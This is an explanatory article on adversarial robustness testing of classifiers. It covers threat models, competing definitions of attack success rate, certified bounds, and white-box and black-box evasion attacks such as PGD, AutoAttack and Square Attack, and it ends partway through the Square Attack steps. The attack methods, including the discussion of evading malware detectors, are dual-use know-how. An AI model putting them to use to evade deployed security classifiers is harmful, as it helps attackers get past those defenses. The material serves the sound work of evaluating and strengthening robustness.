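# Adversarial robustness testing of machine-learning classifiers: how attacks are run and how a maximum success rate can be certified

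## What an adversarial test measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an e-mail as spam or legitimate, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of held-out test inputs that it labels correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier will perform when someone is trying to make it fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, to make the classifier get it wrong. Even a highly accurate classifier may have an adversarial example very close to almost every input. Adversarial robustness testing is the search for these examples. Testers usually report the results as percentages, but "success rate" can mean at least three different quantities, only one of which is a maximum.

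The subject began with spam filtering, which Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated as a game. Each alteration to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the set with the lowest total penalty that gets the message through. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, extended evasion from simple filters to any classifier whose score has a gradient. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that imperceptible changes to a photograph could alter a deep network's answer, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Much of the later literature dates the field from 2014, when this result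 drew attention, but Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call that dating a misconception.

### Scores, margins and gradients

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the highest-scoring class. The margin of an input is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign gives the label. Dalvi and colleagues already used a quantity of this kind, the "gap" between an e-mail's score and the spam threshold. Their spammer had to change words so that the combined effect on the score exceeded the gap.

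The gradient of a score lists how fast the score rises as each number in the input rises. Training uses gradients with respect to the network's parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The attack of Biggio and colleagues takes a small step in that direction, moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region if it has left it, and repeats until the score stops falling. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same at every input. A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, and an attack that follows it can stop on a flat stretch where the classifier's answer is still correct.

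### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. This specification is called the threat model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One reason the paper gives for stating a threat model is that, without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any experiment could.

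An attacker's capabilities are the set of changes they are allowed to make to an input. Researchers usually describe this set with a norm, which measures the size of a change. The largest size allowed is the perturbation budget, ε.

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. A budget of 8/255 lets every value in an image move by up to 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
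- The L0 norm counts how many numbers change, by whatever amount.

The L∞, L2 and L0 measures rank changes to an image differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small color image by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.03, an L2 size of 1.7 and an L0 size of 3,072. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in all three.

Testers keep changes small because they assume that a small enough change leaves the true class the same, so any change in the classifier's answer is a mistake. But many real attackers don't have to make small changes. A malware author can alter a program as much as she likes, provided it still works. In the PDF malware detector that Biggio and colleagues attacked, the features were counts of keywords in the file. Adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing them tends to corrupt it, so the attack could only increase the counts, a constraint that no norm expresses.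 They also capped the number of additions, and the linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 of them. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) moves further from norms by letting the attacker place snowflakes over a photograph. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats badly, but still defend their use. They argue that robustness inside a norm ball does not carry over to realistic attacks, but that a classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

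An attacker may want the classifier to make any mistake or to give one particular wrong answer, which is called a "targeted" attack. In malware detection, the only mistake that matters is classifying malicious code as benign. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have the model's parameters, to black-box, where they have only its outputs. Biggio and Roli describe a gray-box attacker in between, who knows the kind of model and its features and trains a substitute on separate data. Against the PDF detectors, a substitute trained on 100 files worked almost as well as full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators assume full knowledge, following the cryptographic principle that nobody can count on keeping a mechanism secret.

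The result of an adversarial test also depends on how much effort the attacker can make. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list the number of queries and computing power among the limits that a threat model can set. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate per attempt is therefore different from the success rate per attacker, even for the same classifier.

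### A linear classifier worked through

For a two-class linear classifier, everything can be calculated. Suppose the classifier takes 32-by-32 color images, each made up of 3,072 numbers, and its score is a weighted sum of those numbers in which every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, so an attack can change each number by at most 8/255. Suppose also that an image has a margin of 0.5 and that none of its pixel values are too close to black or white to change by that amount.

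The worst allowed change moves every value by the full 8/255 against the sign of its weight. Each value then takes 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.0003, off the margin. That is nothing much, but there are 3,072 of these contributions and they all pull the same way:

0.01 × (8/255) × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

The margin is gone nearly twice over. Now give each value a change of the same size with a sign chosen by coin flip. The contributions are as large as before but mostly cancel, and their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

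0.01 × (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 0.017

A margin of 0.5 is about 29 standard deviations from the mean. To use it up, at least 2,333 of the 3,072 coin flips would have to land the harmful way, when the expected number is 1,536 with a standard deviation of 28. The probability of this is below 10⁻¹⁷⁹. Random tests would therefore practically never change the image's classification, although an attacker can change it every time.

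*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that the worst-case shift in a linear classifier's score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the shift from a random change grows only with the square root of that number, so the gap widens as images get larger. The paper's linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99% under the worst-case change at a budget of 0.25 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). For an L∞ budget of ε, the worst-case shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For an L2 budget, it is ε times the weights' Euclidean length. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this closed form as the first step of a method for proving properties of deep networks.

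Deep networks are not linear, so the answer can't be calculated in one line of arithmetic, but chosen changes still do more harm than random ones. Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of networks for handwritten digits to 0% with distortions of about 0.06 per pixel. With random noise that had a standard deviation of 1 and left the digits hardly readable, the networks still classified 51% correctly. Similarly, random snow hardly affects classifiers, and light snow with optimized flakes does more harm than heavy random snow. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to a range of resolutions and found that the distortion needed for a given success rate fell as resolution rose. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

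### Three quantities called a success rate

Suppose every image in a test set is like the one above, with a margin of 0.5. Another attacker knows the right direction but uses only half the budget, moving every value by 4/255. This reduces each margin by 0.48, so the attack narrowly fails on every image.

| Quantity | When a case counts as a failure | Value in the linear example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error rate | Some allowed change makes the classifier wrong on this input | 100% |
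| Success rate of one attack procedure | This procedure makes the classifier wrong on this input | 0% for the half-budget attack, 100% for the full one |
| Failure rate over a fixed distribution | This random draw of an input and a change makes the classifier wrong | Below 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |

The worst-case error rate depends only on the classifier, the inputs and the threat model. People mean this rate when they say that attacks succeed at most X% of the time. It also changes with the budget, sometimes abruptly. In this example, it rises from 0% at ε = 4/255 to 100% at 5/255. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting performance against attack strength because the classifier that performs better at one strength can perform worse at another.

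The success rate of a single attack procedure also depends on the skill and patience behind it. When Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF malware detectors with plain gradient descent, neural networks looked much more robust than the other detectors, because the descent stalled where the score was flat. Evasion of the same networks became markedly more successful when the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards the features of legitimate documents. One remedy is to combine procedures. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) presents AutoAttack, a suite that runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any one of them succeeds. The combined success rate is at least as high as that of any single attack in the suite, but it may still fall short of the worst case.

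One advantage of a failure rate over a fixed distribution is that plain sampling can estimate it. This rate measures how often a system fails by accident, but sampling can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. The rate also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because an attacker does not draw inputs from the tester's distribution.

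### The denominator

Even with a fixed test procedure, the reported percentage depends on which inputs the tester includes in the denominator. The classifier gets some inputs wrong before any attack, and the tester can either count these as failures or exclude them. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after the attacks. The error rate under attack is measured over all inputs and equals 1 − robust accuracy. The success rate is measured over only the inputs first classified correctly and equals 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy). *VanillaBench* (2026) lists an image classifier with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.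 The same run therefore gives an error rate under attack of 37.9% and a success rate of 21.2%.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. For example, classifier A might have 80% clean accuracy and 56% robust accuracy, and classifier B 60% and 45%. Attacks succeed on 30% of the inputs that A classifies correctly and 25% of those that B does, so B is more robust by that measure. Over all inputs, however, A is wrong 44% of the time under attack and B 55%. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers the rate over correctly classified inputs because it separates robustness from ordinary accuracy, which is reasonable for comparing attacks or defenses. For someone affected by the classifier's mistakes, the rate over all inputs seems more useful.

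Success rates can also be underestimated when the original images are missing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimated them from the drop in accuracy relative to a similar set of unattacked images, and reports that the estimates were 3.09 percentage points too low on average across 36 models and 19 attacks. By chance, the models correctly classified some attacked images that they had misclassified before the attack, which made the drop in accuracy smaller.

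### Two bounds on one unknown

For a deep network the worst-case error rate is almost always out of reach of exact calculation. What testers can do is close in on it from both sides. An attack that succeeds settles one input for good: there is an allowed change that causes a mistake, and here it is. An attack that fails settles nothing, since, as *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) puts the matter, the network may still be vulnerable to a more effective attack or one that nobody has tried. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the answer on a given input, and it holds whatever the attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. So, for a fixed test set and threat model, and counting over all inputs:

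error rate under the attacks that were run ≤ worst-case error rate ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test images right. Attacks break 300 of these, and a proof method certifies 480. Adding the 50 images that were already wrong gives at least 350 worst-case errors, and there can be at most 520 because 480 images are certified. The worst-case error rate therefore lies between 35% and 52%, and the remaining 170 images have neither a known attack nor a proof. Better attacks can raise the lower bound and better proofs can reduce the upper bound without any change to the classifier. On five fixed networks, Chiu and colleagues improved certified accuracy by between 17% and 57.5% over earlier methods through tighter reasoning alone. In the linear example the two bounds are equal, because comparing the margin with 0.96 decides every image.

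The bounds swap when results are reported as accuracy instead of attack success rate. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents robust accuracy as the upper bound and certified accuracy as the lower bound. The paper also uses this ordering to check its own work, since a successful attack on a certified input would expose an error in the proof or the code, and no such attack succeeded. Biggio and Roli describe white-box attacks as giving "upper bounds" on the damage, by which they mean the damage that attackers with less knowledge could do. The same figure is a lower bound on the damage possible under the whole threat model. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) apply the same two bounds to the training loss, the penalty that a network learns to reduce.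 Training on attacks reduces the lower bound, and certified training reduces the upper bound.

A certificate establishes that a classifier's answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which makes it certifiable everywhere but useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but calculating it requires the true labels, which are not available when the classifier is in use.

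Both bounds apply only to the test images. Extending them to new images from the same source requires a statistical allowance for sampling. That allowance isn't enough if the attacker picks her own starting image, because she has no reason to pick at random. If 350 of 1,000 photographs are known to be breakable and any photograph will do, she will start with one of those 350.

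## Experiments with full access to the model

Attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, and the better they search, the closer that bound is to the true rate. Most published robustness figures for image classifiers come from white-box experiments, in which the tester runs a few standard gradient-based attacks on a fixed set of test images and counts the images that the classifier still labels correctly under every attack.

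### Searching inside a fixed budget

Let L(x, y) be a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an input x whose true class is y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step. It moves every value of the input by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input. For a linear classifier, this step is exactly the worst change that an L∞ budget allows. In the earlier example with 3,072 numbers, it changed the score by nearly twice the margin. For a deep network, the gradient describes L only in the immediate neighborhood of x, and a step of size ε may well go outside that neighborhood.

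Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π[xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))]

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under the L∞ norm, Π clips each pixel value to within ε of its original and to the valid range. Under L2, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length 1, and Π shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε. The search usually starts from a random point in the region, and the tester can restart it from several others.

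An image with only two pixels, both at 0.5, is enough to show the difference. Let the budget be 0.1 in the L∞ norm, let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose that the margin is

m(a, b) = 0.28 − 2a − b + 30ab

The last term is what makes this classifier nonlinear. The slope of the margin in a is −2 + 30b, and the slope in b is −1 + 30a, so each depends on where the other pixel has got to. The attack lowers the margin, which amounts to using −m as the loss. At the start both slopes are negative, so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1. The margin there is 0.28 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.28, exactly what it was before. PGD with a step size of 0.05 does better:

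| Point | a | b | Margin | Slope in a | Slope in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | −2 | −1 |
| After step 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.205 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| After step 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 | −2 | 2 |
| After step 3 | 0.10 (clipped from 0.15) | −0.05 | −0.02 | | |

After the first step, the slope in b has changed sign, so the attack then moves that pixel in the opposite direction. The third step would push a past the budget, so the projection brings it back to 0.10. The margin is now negative, and the image is misclassified.

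PGD can fail too. If the random start is a = −0.05, b = 0.08, the first step leads to the corner a = −0.1, b = 0.1, where the margin is 0.08. Both slopes there point out of the permitted region, so the projection undoes every further step and the search stays at the corner. A tester who ran only this search would wrongly count the image as robust, which is why PGD is usually restarted from several random points.

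### Searching for the smallest change

A fixed-budget attack answers a question about one value of ε. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, distinguish such attacks from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The best-known of these is the attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. In its simplest untargeted form, it minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

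where δ is the change and m the margin. The first term keeps the change small. The second is a penalty for as long as the classifier is still right, and it vanishes once the answer is wrong, so the attack spends no effort on making a mistake more emphatic. Everything depends on the constant c. If it is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the image nearly alone and pay the penalty; if it is too large, the change grows bigger than it needs to be. The attack therefore runs the whole minimization repeatedly to find a good c, often with 10,000 steps in each run, which makes it slow.

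DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in 2016, is much quicker because it treats the network as linear at each step. Write z_y for the score of the true class and z_k for the score of another class k. If the scores really were linear, the L2 distance to the boundary with class k would be

(z_y − z_k) ÷ ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₂

DeepFool computes this distance for every wrong class, moves the input to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats until the predicted class changes. For the L∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference. In the linear example with 3,072 weights, the distance is 0.5 ÷ 30.72, or about 4.15/255, which is why attacks on those images failed with a budget of 4/255 and succeeded with 5/255.

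On the two-pixel image, DeepFool's first step goes to a = 0.112, b = 0.056, where the margin is 0.19 instead of zero. The second goes to a = 0.123, b = −0.022, where the classifier is wrong. This total change has length 0.125, but the nearest point on the boundary is only 0.107 from the original image. Croce and Hein published the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) in 2020, designed to reduce this excess distance. Like DeepFool, it steps to the nearest estimated boundary, but it keeps pixels in their valid range during each step and biases the step towards the original image. When it finds a misclassified image, it moves part of the way back to the original and searches again, keeping the closest adversarial example so far.

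Each of these attacks returns a distance at least as large as the true smallest distance, because the search may have missed a smaller change.

### AutoAttack

To run PGD, the tester has to choose several settings, and a bad choice makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Too large a step makes the search jump back and forth across the region it should explore, while one that is too small keeps it from reaching an adversarial example. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD (APGD), doesn't need to be tuned for each model. It starts with a large step, and whenever the loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.

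Their other repair concerns the loss. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The network computes each class's probability by taking the exponential of its score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Suppose that the scores for four classes are 10, 8, 5 and 3 and the first class is correct. Then p_y is 0.875 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answer on any image, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the loss is then zero, and PGD stays at its starting point. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to an attack while the adversarial examples remain.

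The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale by dividing one difference between scores by another. In the form that aims at a particular wrong class t, it is

−(z_y − z_t) ÷ (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

where z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. With the second class as the target, the four scores above give −2 ÷ 6, or −0.33, and so do the same scores multiplied by 100.

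AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. The first is APGD with cross-entropy loss, and the second is APGD with the targeted DLR loss, which aims at the most likely wrong classes one after another. The third is a targeted version of FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients. Each attack receives only the images that survived the earlier ones. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds, because the worst-case error rate depends only on whether a harmful change exists. Averaging the four success rates would instead give the expected success rate of an attacker who tries only one attack, chosen at random.

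According to Talluri (2026) in *AUTO-ART*, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original publication in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. On later models, AutoAttack's advantage over a long PGD run is smaller but still matters. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes measurements on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 4/255. For 11 of the robust classifiers, accuracy is between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps. The gap varies enough between models to change their ranking. One wide residual network is more accurate than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% against 46.0%) but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% against 43.1%).

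### Adversarial training and its record

What these tests mostly measure is adversarial training, the one broad family of defenses that has kept a substantial part of its robustness under strong attack. The idea is to train the network on adversarial examples of its own. Formally, training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average, over the training data, of

max L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

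For each batch of images, the training program runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters so that the network does better on the altered images. With ten PGD steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation. The program can't compute exactly the maximum loss that an allowed change could cause, so the network learns to resist the changes that PGD found, and its robustness to other changes has to be tested. Pan, Wu and colleagues note in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) that robustness on new images can get worse as training goes on. Larger training sets help, and most of the recent progress has involved training on millions of synthetic images.

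The public record of that progress is RobustBench, a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on models that researchers submit. Its main list uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The first three rows below are history:

| Training | Published | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD (Madry and colleagues) | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
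| The same approach with extra unlabeled photographs | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model, a very large convolutional network called WideResNet-94-16, still holds first place. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 robust models on this list, none from later than 2024. The leader misclassifies at least 26.3% of the test images under attacks that make changes most people would hardly notice.

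RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced, and its maintainers invite outsiders to attack the entries in ways that AutoAttack doesn't. Adding an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that took account of the operation cut it to 73.10%. The same addition took another network from 71.07% to 72.08%, and a tailored attack then reduced that to 68.94%. Restarting standard attacks can also lower the figure. One older defense fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after a restart of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack.

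For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255. The highest figure on the leaderboard appears to be the 62.12% mentioned earlier, for a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse added in 2024. Given what happened to MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, this figure may be too high. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured 32.2% for an ImageNet model from 2019. Scale seems to help on ImageNet too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

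### The same attack in different code

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack's implementation as well as its algorithm. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure how much the implementation matters. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six public libraries and from the inventors' own code. They ran these on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is one forward pass through the network to get the scores or one backward pass to get a gradient, so an ordinary gradient attack could take at most 1,000 steps.

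To compare attacks without fixing ε, AttackBench uses the curve of robust accuracy against the budget. For each image it takes the smallest adversarial change that any of the attacks found, which gives a best curve for the model, and then scores each attack by

(B − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (B − area under the best curve)

B is the area that would result if no attack worked, which is clean accuracy times the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. If B is 9, the best curve has an area of 3 and another attack's curve has an area of 4, that attack scores (9 − 4) ÷ (9 − 3) = 5 ÷ 6, or 83%.

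Cinà and colleagues found that APGD under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the original code and about 26% in a library called ART. ART's version makes five random starts by default, while the original makes one, so ART's version used up its queries before trying small budgets. Its low score therefore reflects its default settings under a query cap, and it might do much better with more queries. On ImageNet under L∞, the original code scored 39.1%, against 97% for another library's version, which uses the DLR loss by default instead of the original's cross-entropy. Someone who ran the original code with its default settings would have had good reason to trust it, but would have badly overestimated the robustness of those ImageNet models.

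Some attack implementations were faulty. With no limit on the size of a change, any image can be turned into a picture of something else, so every working attack should succeed every time. One library's version of an L2 attack succeeded only 38% of the time, and other implementations crashed partway through a batch. A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), traces unreliable results to three habits: testing on different models with different metrics, rewriting attacks without checking them against the original, and letting some attacks use far more computation than others. All three can make a model seem more robust than it is.

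### A curve in place of one budget

AutoAttack has no built-in way to tell a strong defense from a weak search, and it reports on one budget at a time. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing it with a set of minimum-norm attacks that share a fixed number of queries. If d(x) is the smallest adversarial change that the set finds for image x, the robust accuracy at any budget is

ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε

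so that a single run yields the whole curve. Images that the model gets wrong from the start have d(x) = 0.

A greedy procedure divided the queries among the attacks, at each round giving more to whichever attack would gain the most per query on AttackBench's score. It used 17 robust models to choose the allocation and kept 13 others for testing, with 1,000 images per model and totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. With the largest total, at the perturbation budgets where AutoAttack is normally run, the new set found at least as many adversarial examples as AutoAttack on all 13 test models under L2, on 10 under L1 and on 5 under L∞. Its average advantage was 1.5 points under L2 and 0.6 under L1. Under L∞, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack also often needed fewer queries, at most 6,691 on these models. The main reason to use the new method is therefore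 its performance across the curve, since it is slightly worse than AutoAttack at the most popular benchmark setting.

The curves show changes in ranking that robust accuracy at a single budget does not. As Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞. Under L∞, however, only one pair of models changed places beyond the usual budget, so most of the changes must happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy still decides much of the order. The choice of norm matters more than the size of the budget. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L∞ kept 66.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, but only 7.8% under an L1 budget of 12. That L1 budget is an eighth of the total change from altering every value by 8/255, but the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels.

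Because every d(x) is an upper bound, further queries can lower the curve but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. If a new defense's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defense's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new defense and stop. This comparison holds only for these attacks, because a better attack might lower the established defense's curve considerably. The set contains only white-box gradient attacks, so a defense that masks its gradients could still look strong.

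### What AutoAttack leaves standing

Two studies from 2025 took the standard test apart, the first to see which components earn their cost. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, ran parts of AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against three adversarially trained networks and a fourth that relies on masked gradients. These are the shares of images on which each network was wrong at 8/255, apparently counting those it got wrong before the attack:

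| Attacks run | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Network with masked gradients | Queries per image (WideResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% | 196 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

On the first three networks, the two versions of APGD accounted for practically all the successful attacks and used about a fifth of the queries. Random starting points changed the results by at most about 0.1 points, and not always in the attacker's favor. Dropping the last two attacks would be risky, because Square Attack broke another 10.9% of the images on the fourth network, and a tester doesn't know in advance which kind of network she has. FAB's zeros understate its strength, since it was run only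 on images that APGD had failed to break. When Pan and colleagues ran the components separately on a similar WideResNet, FAB alone brought robust accuracy down to 68.26%, compared with 70.36% for APGD with cross-entropy and 67.78% for targeted APGD. FAB is a good attack, but it mostly breaks the same images as targeted APGD.

Pan and colleagues built the Constraint Relaxation attack to test whether the agreement among AutoAttack's components means that they miss little. The attack targets likely wrong classes one at a time, with a step size α that starts at half the budget ε and halves every 30 steps. For the first third of each 30-step stretch, the search may leave the permitted region and go up to ε + α from the original image. Later in the stretch, one step brings it back to within ε − α. At every step, the attack clips a copy of the current image to the budget and checks whether the classifier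 gets that copy wrong, so every success it reports is within the budget.

The attack produced a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust models from RobustBench, with on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. This reduction in computation matters because AutoAttack needed 114.6 hours on one graphics processor to evaluate one of the two leading CIFAR-10 models and 177 hours for the other. The differences in accuracy are small. Robust accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59% on the top model, and the biggest drop among the 30 best CIFAR-10 models was 0.71 points. Searching outside the region accounts for only part of the result, because without it the attack still matched AutoAttack's 73.71% on the top model.

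On one WideResNet, the new attack broke all of the test images that AutoAttack broke, plus 18 more, out of 10,000. To check whether AutoAttack had been unlucky with those 18, Pan and colleagues ran it on them again with 100 different random seeds. It succeeded in between 5% and 47% of the runs on eight of the images. It failed in all 100 runs on the other ten, although each has an adversarial example within the budget, which anyone can verify by running the network on it. Both attacks failed on another 6,755 images, and neither can show how many of these also have adversarial examples within the budget.

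## Experiments with queries, transferred examples and physical objects

Most attackers outside a laboratory can't compute a gradient, because the company that runs the classifier keeps its parameters secret. They can still submit inputs and see the outputs, or prepare an adversarial example on a different model and hope that it works on the target. Experiments under these restrictions measure how many queries and how much money and effort an attack requires, which white-box experiments leave out.

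### Estimating a gradient from scores

A score-based attack sees the classifier's score or probability for each class. It can measure the slope of the margin m in any direction u by taking a small step h each way:

slope along u ≈ [m(x + hu) − m(x − hu)] ÷ 2h

Repeating this for every pixel value gives the whole gradient and takes two queries per value. A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoided some of these queries by updating a small batch of pixels at a time, starting with the ones that seemed to matter most. The attack did about as well as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, but it still needed a great many queries.

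Another method needs fewer queries because it changes all the values at once. The attacker draws a random direction, measures the slope along it, multiplies the direction by that slope, and averages the results over many directions. The average tends towards the true gradient. With only a few directions it is mostly noise, but it still points slightly towards the true gradient. In the linear example with 3,072 weights, the exact gradient takes 6,144 queries. After 50 random directions, or 100 queries, the estimate has the right sign for only about 55% of the values. Moving every value by 8/255 according to those signs reduces the margin by about 0.10, compared with 0.96 for the exact gradient and almost nothing for random signs. About 3,000 queries are enough to remove the whole margin of 0.5.

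Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, combined this estimate with PGD and attacked an ImageNet network at an L∞ budget of 0.05. Every attack was targeted, with a wrong class chosen at random. They also gave the price of a commercial image classifier at the time, at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries, from which the last column follows:

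| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When the attacker sees only the top class and its probability, the target class's probability is hidden unless that class is on top. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually blends in the original image while keeping the target class on top. If the classifier returns no probabilities, the attack instead measures the share of small random changes to the current image that leave the target label in place. Each measurement takes many queries, which explains most of the increase to 2.7 million queries.

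### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient altogether. Their attack, which later became the fourth component of AutoAttack, makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. Under the L∞ norm it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each color channel up or down by the full budget ε, at random.
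2. Pick a square at a random position. For each color channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and set the change to that value throughout the square.
3. Query the classifier. If the margin has fallen, keep the new square, and otherwise restore what was there before.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the classifier is wrong or the queries run out.

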